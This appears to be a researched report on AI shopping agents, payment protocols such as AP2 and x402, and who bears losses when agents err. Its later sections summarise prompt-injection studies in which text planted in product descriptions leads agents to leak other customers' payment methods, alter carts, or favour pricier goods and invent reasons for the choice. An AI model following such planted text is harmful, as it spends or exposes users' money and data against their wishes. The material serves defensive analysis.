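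A person signs the agent's mandate with her own passkey. The mandate names the services, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The agent can then do routine work without asking. For actions marked as high-risk, the program sends a description to her phone and waits until she approves that one action. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new mandate may not allow more than the old one. AP2 has no rules yet for these handovers.

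The Agent Authenticator focuses on programming agents and other software that signs in to online services, rather than on shopping. One incident that Ganesan reviews shows why a credential's scope matters as much as its storage. In 2025, a malicious message in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. A single access token covered every repository the user could reach. Replacing the token with an equally powerful key in secure hardware would not have stopped the leak, but limiting the key to one repository would have. Ganesan accepts that a misled agent can still misuse any service its mandate permits.

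The design is also untested. Ganesan, its only author, has not built a full implementation and supports the design with an informal security argument. Where a service doesn't support the new signatures, the program may fall back on a broker that obtains an ordinary token.

### What is in use and what is still a draft

AP2 has a public specification and sample code, but the samples only simulate the payment companies. When Aviv and colleagues wanted to test attacks on version 0.2, they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. The evidence for AP2 is therefore mostly about its design, and there is no record yet of how often its checks stop bad purchases or block good ones.

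Shops can add AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting shops with shopping agents. In UCP, the mandates are an extension that becomes active only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. A shop can use UCP to sell through Google's AI services without the mandates. AP2's documentation recommends adding them for purchases made when the user is absent.

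Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google says it did this to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on how agents prove their identity, along with plans for payment specifications. The payment work starts from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user approved. One goal in the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* is to let agents sign in for people without holding their raw credentials.

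Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance, while OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Okta are among the companies leading the identity group. These companies could put a common standard into wide use. But they also compete, and Kaushik warns that without coordination their protocols will end up representing consent in incompatible ways.

The FIDO work was still under way in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. A later report from FIDO's conference, Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that NIST, the US standards agency, received around 650 responses to a paper on agent identity. NIST found people divided over whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones, with more in favour of adapting. It had also noticed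 people sharing too many of their credentials with their agents. At the same conference, the technology chief of the identity company iProov raised the case of an agent that can show a valid passkey sign-in even though nobody has verified what its user wanted it to do.

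## The view that losses should be capped and repaid

Supporters of the third view accept that approvals and signed mandates both let some bad purchases through. They would give the agent only a small sum, so that no single failure costs much, and agree in advance on who covers its losses.

Payment cards already work this way. Criminals often steal card numbers, yet people keep using cards, largely because a theft rarely costs the cardholder much. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, US law typically limits a cardholder's share of unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if she gives her bank adequate notice. The card networks' "zero liability" rules often reduce her share to nothing. The issuer repays her first and can then recover the money through a chargeback. This takes the payment back from the merchant's bank, and usually from the merchant,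 unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

Disputes of this kind are routine. Mușat (2026), an editor at the payments publication The Paypers, cites an industry estimate of nearly 261 million disputed charges worldwide in 2025, rising to 324 million by 2028.

The best argument for a cap is that it limits losses whatever their cause. An agent with $50 can lose only $50 to theft, deception or misjudgement, even if prompt injection remains unsolved. A clear rule on who pays for losses also gives that party a reason to prevent them. If AI companies had to pay when an agent ordered the wrong toner, they would probably put more work into making sure agents identify the printer correctly.

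A cap limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. One hostile web page could take $50 from each of several thousand agents, and each owner would see only a small charge. Someone still has to look for patterns across accounts, as banks do with card fraud.

### Small balances and single-use cards

The simplest cap is a prepaid account. The office manager loads $200 for paper and toner, and the assistant has to stop when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups would remove that cap. A digital wallet that only stores the details of her other cards would too, because the assistant could spend up to the limits on those cards. US rules similarly do not count a wallet as a prepaid account if it cannot hold money itself, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

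A virtual card is a card number that exists only in software, and its issuer can restrict it to a set amount or a single purchase. The payment company Stripe uses such cards in Link, its wallet with more than 300 million users, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026. Stripe creates a one-time card for the exact purchase amount, the agent pays with it, and Stripe charges the customer's own card.

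Once the card has been used, a copied number is worthless, as with a single-use payment token. But matching the card to the price of the order does not by itself keep the order within budget. If the assistant orders $500 worth of toner, a $500 card will pay for it unless something has first checked the price against the manager's limit.

Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about these cards. The networks class them as commercial cards, which on average cost merchants more in fees than the customer's own card would, and some merchants say the temporary numbers make returns harder to process. Link also uses agent tokens from the two networks, which carry information about what the customer wants and how much she will spend. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been slow to accept these tokens.

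Early reports of losses include a lot of guesswork. Some payment executives told the Journal that agents' purchases are returned more often than purchases people make themselves and lead to more fraud, including orders from fake shops that never deliver. They gave no figures, and agents still make few purchases.

### Wallets owned by the agent

Some developers give the agent its own wallet on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The agent's software controls the wallet with a private key. The wallet holds stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The agent can spend them directly on websites through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) cites an estimate that x402 was handling payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026.

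The name comes from 402, the code that a web server can return to mean "Payment Required". Documentation from the blockchain networks Polygon and Avalanche describes roughly these steps:

1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a page of market data.
2. The server returns code 402 with the price, the currency, the network and the address to pay.
3. The wallet software writes a payment authorisation that names the payer, the recipient, the amount and an expiry time, and includes a number that is valid once. It signs this with the wallet's private key and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
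4. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on its behalf. The facilitator checks the signature. No money moves during this check, as Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, where the stablecoin's own program moves the money from the agent's wallet to the seller.
6. The server delivers the data with a receipt.

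In Avalanche's example, the payment is one cent and the authorisation expires after 65 seconds. No person approves anything, and the seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is.

x402 payments have no card dispute process because no card issuer or network is involved. Network rules let a card issuer take a payment back, but in an x402 payment, the stablecoins go straight to the seller. The facilitator never holds the funds, according to the internet company Cloudflare, so it can't return them. The seller can choose to send a refund, but no bank can force one. The wallet's owner may also lack the legal protection of a bank customer. US rules on debit payments cover accounts that a financial institution holds, and a wallet controlled only by the owner's key probably isn't such an account.

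This is reasonable for a one-cent payment, because a dispute would cost far more than the payment. The wallet's balance then limits the loss, in place of the chargebacks that protect card users, though this works less well for a $300 flight.

A small balance can also disappear quickly. Stantchev describes a "wallet drain", in which a malicious server asks for an inflated price or draws the agent into a loop of small payments. His remedy is a program between the agent and the protocol that checks limits per payment, per server and over any 24 hours before anything is signed. He tested how well the program removes personal data from payment requests, but not how much money the limits would save.

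He also warns that a thief could submit a signed payment a second time, because x402 has no one-time number at the application level. That seems overstated, since Avalanche's example has such a number inside the signed authorisation and *x402 Specification v2* includes measures against this kind of replay.

### One disputed purchase under US law

Suppose the runner doesn't use mandates. She gives her agent her card number and tells it to spend at most $120 on one pair of running shoes. It buys three pairs for $300 in a final sale. No criminal is involved, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. Whether she can get her money back depends partly on how she paid.

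**Debit cards** fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. A consumer who lends her card to a cousin who spends too much is therefore fully liable, and the runner is probably in the same position with her agent.

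Objecting that an agent isn't a cousin doesn't seem to help her. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But if the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself, and if the company that runs the agent made the payment, she gave that company her card.

**With a credit card**, the Truth in Lending Act, implemented by Regulation Z, caps her liability for unauthorised charges at $50. The cap doesn't cover charges made with "actual, implied or apparent authority", as the court explained in Justia's *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that somebody may act for her. CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*, also covers the cousin. It says that a cardholder who lets a relative or co-worker use her card is liable when that person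 exceeds the authority given, until she notifies the issuer.

Under the commentary, state law determines who has authority. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court noted that courts rely mainly on agency law, the general rules on when one person can bind another. Those rules developed for people, and in an alert on Mondaq, a law firm says only that apparent authority "arguably covers" an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

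If she paid by credit card and the shop won't resolve a valid complaint, she can also raise it with the card issuer, up to the amount she still owes for the purchase. This would help if the shoes never arrived or were not the ones the agent ordered, but it doesn't help here because the shop did nothing wrong. The law firm expects some customers to present a purchase they regret as a delivery problem, in which case the merchant usually bears the loss.

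**With a wire transfer**, she would be worst off. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers wires and commercial payment orders. According to the law firm, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it. Shoppers rarely pay by wire, but businesses do pay suppliers this way.

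The outcome of the credit card case would be harder to predict if a hostile web page had prompted the purchase. The commentary on Regulation Z treats a charge as unauthorised when someone obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The runner could argue that whoever planted the text on the page initiated the purchase. The issuer could reply that her own agent placed the order with a card she had given it. The commentary does not mention software, so a court would have to decide between these readings.

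Ordinary theft is much simpler. If a stranger copies her credit card number and uses it online, the issuer can't charge her even the $50, because the number and other details printed on the card don't identify who is using it.

The office manager has less protection than the runner if she pays by company debit card, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes. The $50 cap on credit cards also covers business cards, but an issuer may agree on a higher limit with a business that gives cards to ten or more employees.

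### Banks and AI companies pass the loss along

Some banks are writing the strict reading into their contracts. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that under Wells Fargo terms effective 24 November 2026, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised. From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's terms will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does. Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab have also moved to block outside agents from acting inside customers' accounts. Executives at some banks told the Wall Street Journal that they plan to treat an agent with a card like a friend or relative with a card.

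The law firm on Mondaq considers the question of who bears the loss largely settled between customer and bank, but wide open between the customer and the company that supplied the agent. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every condition she set, but she can't realistically use it.

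A separate legal article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized". The customer delegated something to a genuine agent and the merchant acted in good faith, but the customer didn't agree to this result. Each party has a plausible argument. The customer never wanted the ticket, the airline received a valid order, the bank saw a valid card, and the AI company can point to the customer's settings.

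*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that, that same week, a senior New York State attorney warned that terms of service may not fully protect these companies, because customers could sue them for selling a defective product. Neither statement is a ruling, and suing over $180 of extra shoes would cost the runner more than she could win.

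### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly. The customer normally bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval for an online purchase must be tied to a particular amount and payee.

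This suits a runner who approves the final order herself, but it works poorly when an agent chooses the shop and price after she has left, because she had no final amount or payee to approve. If she gives the agent her security codes so it can approve payments for her, the bank may accuse her of gross negligence. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on new rules to replace the directive.

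The same difficulty exists in Britain. Laurence Booth, who runs the payment company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that UK payment and dispute rules largely assume a person is making the purchase. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises but does not answer the question of how systems that behave unpredictably can meet the fixed requirements of payment law.

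### What American Express has promised

American Express has offered to cover some of the losses that the law leaves with the customer. On 14 April 2026 it announced purchase protection for errors by registered AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly strict:

- The customer must have a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
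- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the customer's purchase intent, a record of what she wanted that she has confirmed.
- The purchase must differ from that record, and she must first try to return it where a return is possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the mistake. The runner would have a strong claim over the three pairs for $300, because her record would show one pair and $120.

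She would have a much weaker claim if she had asked for the "best" running shoes. American Express may refuse claims where the request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. That limit makes sense, since the company would otherwise be insuring people's taste. But people use agents partly because they can make vague requests. An order for one pair at $120 is precise enough for a mandate check to block the mistake before any money moves, but neither the check nor the refund does much to protect someone who orders the "best" shoes.

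American Express told Mușat that it would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud, which has its own existing claims process, and not as an agent error. The company doesn't explain in its published terms which process applies when an agent works normally but has read a hostile web page. Merchants would also be protected from chargebacks when an agent makes a mistake in a properly authenticated purchase. American Express can promise this more easily than most banks because it acts as issuer, network and acquirer, and so controls the dispute rules on all sides.

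None of this was in force by October 2026. American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future", and ABC Money reported that month that the full terms had not yet been published. Intent Intelligence, the company's method for recording what a customer wants, had no live integrations. American Express may also change the terms at any time. It has made a public commitment but has not yet paid any claims by which to judge that commitment.

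### The six banks' complaint

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for purchases by AI agents. The principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*. They are voluntary and have no timetable (InfoCom, *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI*, 2026). The banks plan a further paper on how to put them into practice.

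Their main complaints about losses are the "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when something goes wrong, as quoted by PYMNTS, and a dispute process that leaves out some of the companies involved. They want all of those companies to take part, and they want liability to depend on where the risk or mistake entered. InfoCom adds that merchants fear more chargebacks for reasons they can't control.

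The principle seems fair but may not identify a single responsible party. If a shop's page contains planted text, the AI company's model follows it and the runner's instructions were vague, all three parties contributed to the mistake. The banks also have a financial interest in the rule they propose, because they usually repay customers first and the rule would move some of that cost to AI companies.

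The banks have a stronger case when they warn about the choice of payment method. The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports their concern that agents may steer people towards methods with weaker protection. One possible motive, according to InfoCom, is that the agent's provider may earn a higher commission or save on computing costs. An agent that pays in stablecoins when it could have used a credit card gives up its user's right to dispute the charge, perhaps without her noticing. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to choose the payment method themselves and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's recommendation to use credit cards online.

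Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment and technology companies were already moving ahead when the banks published their principles. The banks are also inconsistent. According to the Wall Street Journal, agents can shop with cards from Bank of America and Capital One, but both banks have moved to keep agents out of customers' deposit accounts.

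### Losses that a refund doesn't cover

The main objection to this view is that it only works when the harm is entirely financial. American Express might refund a useless flight and perhaps a hotel room, but the passenger has still missed her sister's wedding. Even a one-cent x402 payment can disclose personal data, which a refund can't undo. Stantchev points out that the request may contain a name, an email address or a social security number, which the seller and the facilitator receive before any money moves.

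The office manager's other errand hardly involves money. If the assistant lets a stranger into the server room, there is no charge to dispute, and limiting the balance to $50 would not have prevented the entry.

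## Whether limits set in advance can hold an agent that has been misled

A spending cap should limit the damage when someone tricks an agent into a bad purchase, though it does nothing to protect a server room. AP2 relies on such caps because its designers don't expect to prevent prompt injection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that even when planted text leads an agent to a bad product, checking those limits ensures that "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded".

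Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for web developers, says that safety inside a language model cannot be guaranteed. It also warns that a trustworthy site can pass on an attacker's instructions, for example in its user comments.

Limits set in advance may not hold an agent that has been misled. A limit may already be wrong when the user signs it, the software may fail to enforce it, or the harm may have little to do with the amount or the payee.

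### Attacks hidden in product descriptions

The first published attacks on AP2 came in January 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) built a shopping agent on the protocol with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and gave it one task, finding basketball shoes. In normal runs, it recommended outdoor shoes to a customer who wanted to play outdoors. The researchers then changed the description of another pair to include a claim of a brand partnership and an instruction to rank that pair first. The agent followed the instruction and made up a reason why these shoes suited the customer best. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the system to return another customer's data.

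This experiment was small, with one model, one task and ten trials per condition. The ranking attack also couldn't complete a purchase by itself, because the customer still had to choose from the list and approve the order. The experiment shows that a merchant can bias an agent's advice, but it doesn't test a spending limit.

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, reported a larger set of tests on the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a merchant who plants text in product descriptions, and they tried three attacks:

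| Attack | What the planted text gets the agent to do | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| Branded Whisper | Build a cart that differs from what the shop displayed | 50 | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | Recommend a more expensive product because the cheaper one is supposedly unavailable | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that AP2's sample agents use by default. The third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of trials against the older model, so the newer one is more vulnerable to this attack.

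The researchers improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds without changing the model. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The final rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against a small model, not how often an ordinary shop page misleads an agent.

Vault Whisper exposes only labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers, but the limits in an AP2 mandate can't prevent it, because the agent requests payment methods from the wallet before it has a cart or a mandate. An ordinary access check would help, since the wallet could return payment methods only for the logged-in customer. Louck and colleagues reported the problem to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it.

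### What AP2's own limits stopped

The agent in these tests had no spending limits. AP2's sample code includes one shopping agent for users who are present and another for users who are away. Louck and colleagues attacked the agent for users who are present, whose developers left the limits blank because the user confirms the cart herself. AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The success rates therefore show that a misled agent can get valid signatures on a bad order, but not that it can get past a limit.

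Another part of the study comes closer to testing that. The researchers had also given 27 models false claims about prices, extras, payees and replacement products. They took the cases in which a model had acted on the claim and ran AP2's own checks on the results, using the kinds of limits that the second sample agent fills in:

- The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments that would have gone to the attacker.
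- A maximum set at the price of the requested product rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price. These would have cost $401.35 when the shop had displayed $349.
- The same maximum accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra, because the total had not changed.
- A tight maximum rejected all 567 orders for a more expensive product, but a generous budget for that category of goods did not.

This is the best direct evidence for AP2's claim, and it supports the claim on the amount and the payee. The limits worked however badly the model had been fooled. But the researchers applied the checks to recorded results, and the attacks were not designed to get around them. A merchant who expected a limit might charge slightly less than the likely maximum.

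AP2's list of permitted goods might catch the unwanted extras, but AP2 relies on the merchant to enforce the list, and in these attacks the merchant is cheating.

### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than an instruction

Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper both give the agent a command. A product description should not tell an agent which accounts to look up, so developers can train a model to ignore commands in such text. Selection Whisper uses a statement instead of a command, for example that the shop has discontinued the cheaper product and replaced it with a more expensive one.

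An agent can't shop if it ignores merchants' statements that a product is discontinued. It has to rely on merchants for sizes, prices and stock, and shops do discontinue products. A false statement looks just like a true one, and the agent draws a reasonable conclusion from it.

All seventeen Google models in the study fell for Selection Whisper at least some of the time, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The researchers added one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. A selection of the results:

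| Model | Rate of choosing the promoted product | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 56.1–76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51.2–71.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% | 42.8–57.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.1% | 37.4–58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 31.5–51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 15.8–33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

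These rates come from calls to the models with the developers' default settings and one attempt per trial. Google's larger Pro models did no better than its small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an initial rate of zero only because a length limit cut off its answers before it named a product.

Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a third option, or asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available. So a model can try to verify a claim about stock. But asking the merchant won't expose the lie if the merchant is lying, so a reliable check would need another source.

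A separate comparison suggests that agents act on factual claims more often than on explicit instructions. Recent Claude Opus models followed an instruction to promote a product in 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models did so in 52% and 59%. When the text made a factual claim instead, 27 models from six organisations acted on it in 71.8% of trials overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) and acted on the factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The comparison is only a rough guide because the two sets of scenarios were different.

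Louck and colleagues conclude that a buyer can't reliably get resistance by paying more or choosing a particular company. That seems right for a protocol like AP2, which has to work with whatever model each company uses. A single user could still choose a model that did well, but success in one test may not carry over to another. Louck (2026) found in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* that Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, never followed a planted instruction on an agent marketplace. In the September study, the same model looked up another customer's payment methods in 17 of 20 trials.

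The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the expensive product in all twelve. It never recommended the expensive product when the page lacked the claim. The difference is large, though there were few trials, and a shopping agent normally gets its product information from web pages.

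The attack also worked on two agent systems unrelated to AP2, so AP2 didn't create the problem, though its signatures don't solve it. Adding one sentence made the agent choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on Fetch.ai's uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without that sentence, the agent chose it in none of the 30 trials on either system.

### A defence that blocks two attacks and flags the third

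Louck and colleagues built a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare the agent's actions with what the user authorised and what the shop displayed, so rewording the hostile text doesn't defeat them.

A-VIP defends against Vault Whisper by changing how the agent asks for a payment method. In AP2's sample code, the agent sends the wallet an email address and gets back that person's payment methods. With A-VIP, it sends only the identifier of the current session. The wallet identifies the customer from her login and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. The agent therefore cannot name another customer. The researchers used an automated checker to confirm this property in a small model of the system with three users and two sessions.

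To stop Branded Whisper, the software saves a copy of the shop's listing when the agent sees it. It accepts the signed cart only if:

1. every item appeared in the listing at the same price and in the same currency;
2. the quantity is no greater than the user requested;
3. the total equals the sum of the items, including any separately listed tax or delivery;
4. the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product.

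These checks, together with rules against reusing mandates, rejected all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. They consist of comparisons and sums, and the researchers found no case where the checks blocked a legitimate cart.

The same checks rejected none of the 68 carts that Selection Whisper produced. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price, sold by the merchant that displayed it. The checks had no discrepancy to find because the attack changed only the agent's reason for choosing the product.

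A-VIP therefore flags these orders without blocking them. It asks the user to confirm if she hasn't set a spending limit and the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets her request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for premium products without a spending limit, and none of the eight with one.

A confirmation request helps only if the user reads it, and people approve many such requests by habit. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes needless questions without weakening the protection, but this is true only if the promoted product costs more than the budget. Under their rule, a budget counts as approval, so the agent can buy an overpriced product within it without asking. The rule also doesn't protect against a merchant who promotes a worse product at the lowest price.

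A-VIP also scans for suspicious wording, but the scanner is its weakest part. When the researchers had other language models rewrite the hostile text and try again after each failure, the scanner missed 79% of the instructions to alter a cart and 17% of those to look up another account. It also wrongly blocked 12% of the unusual but harmless texts in a stress test. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so independent tests would be more convincing.

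### When the user signs the wrong limit

All these checks depend on the limits matching what the user asked for. Aviv and colleagues show how a merchant could get the user to sign looser limits.

In the first demonstration, a user asks for one camera for at most $50. Several agents handle the purchase together, and one checks the proposed mandate against her request. A software update has loosened that agent's instructions, so it now accepts a difference if there seems to be a good reason for it.

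The merchant's terms claim that buying a $50 camera may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. A price tool the merchant controls returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping software copies this into the mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no list of allowed shops. The user sees an explanation that the higher limit leaves room for checkout costs, gets no warning and signs the mandate. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature and limit check passes.

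Aviv and colleagues propose that fixed rules outside the language model compare the mandate with the user's limit. The Trusted Surface should also show the exact maximum, make clear when any shop may receive the money, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. To do this, it must get the original $50 limit directly from the user, because the agent may already have changed it.

This demonstration is one of five drawn from a list of 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. The researchers considered five ways of setting up the system. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. In the others, each side has its own tools, several agents split the work, a marketplace sits between the shopper and the sellers, or both sides use the same tool server. Some threats exist only in certain setups. For example, whoever controls a shared tool server can influence both sides of a purchase.

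Eight threats reached the "High" band, which starts at 7 out of 10, in at least one arrangement. The score averages two numbers, one for conventional security severity and one for features of agents that make an attack worse, such as acting without supervision. The researchers then multiply the average by 0.97, because they had only shown the attacks in a test system. Hostile text that reaches an agent before signing gets 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for the agent features:

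(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

One person assigned the original scores. Eight other raters then scored samples from a set of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score. The scores are therefore fairly reproducible, but they rate each threat as if no defences had been added, and they don't measure how often an attack would happen.

Some of the High threats don't require anyone to mislead a language model. In one demonstration, a wallet company serves many shops but doesn't record which shop each payment token belongs to, so one shop can obtain the token of a rival's customer. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs his own agent and marks the payment as low-risk in a field that nobody signs. The payment companies trust the field and skip an extra identity check.

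The researchers ran all of these demonstrations on their own test system, and some of the attacks depend on several weaknesses at once. The camera attack, for instance, needs both a loosened instruction and a price tool that the merchant controls. The demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but they do not establish how common they are.

The team also wrote a scanner to help developers find these weaknesses. It found 14 of the 18 that the team had planted in the test system. All four it missed involved an attacker manipulating the meaning of a transaction, for example through text that the agent reads. Developers may therefore find it easier to check their code than to check how their agents will respond to a dishonest shop.

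### When one permission pays twice

A correct limit can still fail if the same permission works more than once. Suppose the runner's agent sends Northside a signed order for a $115 pair of shoes, gets no answer and sends the order again. If both orders go through, she pays $230 for two pairs, although each payment is below her $120 maximum. This can happen without an attacker, because software often repeats a request when the connection fails. An attacker who finds a valid mandate in a log could also try to reuse it.

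Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated this problem at eBay. They replayed mandates with the same merchant and redirected others to a different one. A program that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of these attacks. The researchers' own verifier stopped all of them with two further checks:

- It calculates a hash from the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope of the actual request, and compares it with the hash in the signed mandate. A mandate for Northside then fails at another shop.
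- It records the one-time number in each mandate and refuses any later request with the same number.

Neither check was enough alone. The hash doesn't prevent a second identical order at the same shop, and the one-time number doesn't stop a thief from using the mandate at the wrong shop if no one has used it yet. These two checks and the signature check together took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second.

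The simpler program stopped nothing because the researchers had built it without any check for reuse. The experiment still shows that the extra protection adds very little time. According to Aviv and colleagues, the experiment dealt with the first version of AP2, and version 0.2 added defences. The current protocol ties each final mandate to the limits it came from, but payment companies still don't have to reject a second purchase under the same open mandate.

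Aviv and colleagues rate replay as a medium threat, at 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use the same mandate at once. They also show how an attacker might avoid the newer defences. A fake merchant service advertises support for AP2 at an address that differs from the real one by one character. If the agent's check is too loose, it accepts the address and the purchase falls back to the older version of the protocol. The agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match and abandoning the purchase otherwise.

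Even a rule against reuse can fail because of timing. If two server processes receive the same permission at almost the same moment, both may find it unused before either has marked it as used. In Louck's test with two processes, a single permission produced two payments in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. When the requests were exactly synchronised, there were always two payments. A single process never paid twice. The remedy is to check and mark the permission in one indivisible step, as Lan and colleagues' verifier does.

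Louck lists 33 flaws in three agent commerce systems, 14 of them in AP2 version 0.2. The flaws are in the software around the model, so a more careful model would not fix them. Most of the evidence on AP2 comes from analysing its sample code, and Louck ran only one of the attacks on AP2 from start to finish. A company that builds a real payment service may correct these flaws or copy them from the sample.

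Reviews of several protocols suggest that AP2 isn't unusual. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined agent commerce across seven protocols and standards, including AP2 and x402, and found that current payment protocols leave gaps in authorisation. They argue that closing these gaps will take changes to models, identity systems, markets and regulation as well as to the protocols. Aviv and colleagues cite another comparison, by Hu and Rong, which found no protocol that fully secures both payment authorisation and accountability for settlement.

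### A limited loss can still be a bad purchase

AP2's designers reasonably say that limits cap the financial damage, provided that the user signs the right ones and the software counts every payment. Under those conditions, an agent completely misled by a shop's page still cannot pay an unlisted merchant or spend more than the maximum. This is a real advantage over giving the agent a card number.

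But limiting the loss doesn't ensure that the user gets the purchase she wanted. Suppose the runner's list of acceptable shoes includes one pair for $80 and another for $115, both with free delivery. She would prefer the cheaper pair, but Northside's page falsely lists it as unavailable, so her agent buys the other. The mandate has worked as intended, because the shoes and the shop are on her lists and the total is below $120, but she has still paid $35 too much.

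The most a shop can gain this way from one purchase is the difference between her limit and the price of the product she would otherwise have bought, which here is $40. She could reduce this by setting a limit of $85, but then a small price increase or a delivery charge would also block an honest purchase. AP2 helps a little, because a shop that can't see her maximum has to guess how much it can charge without exceeding it.

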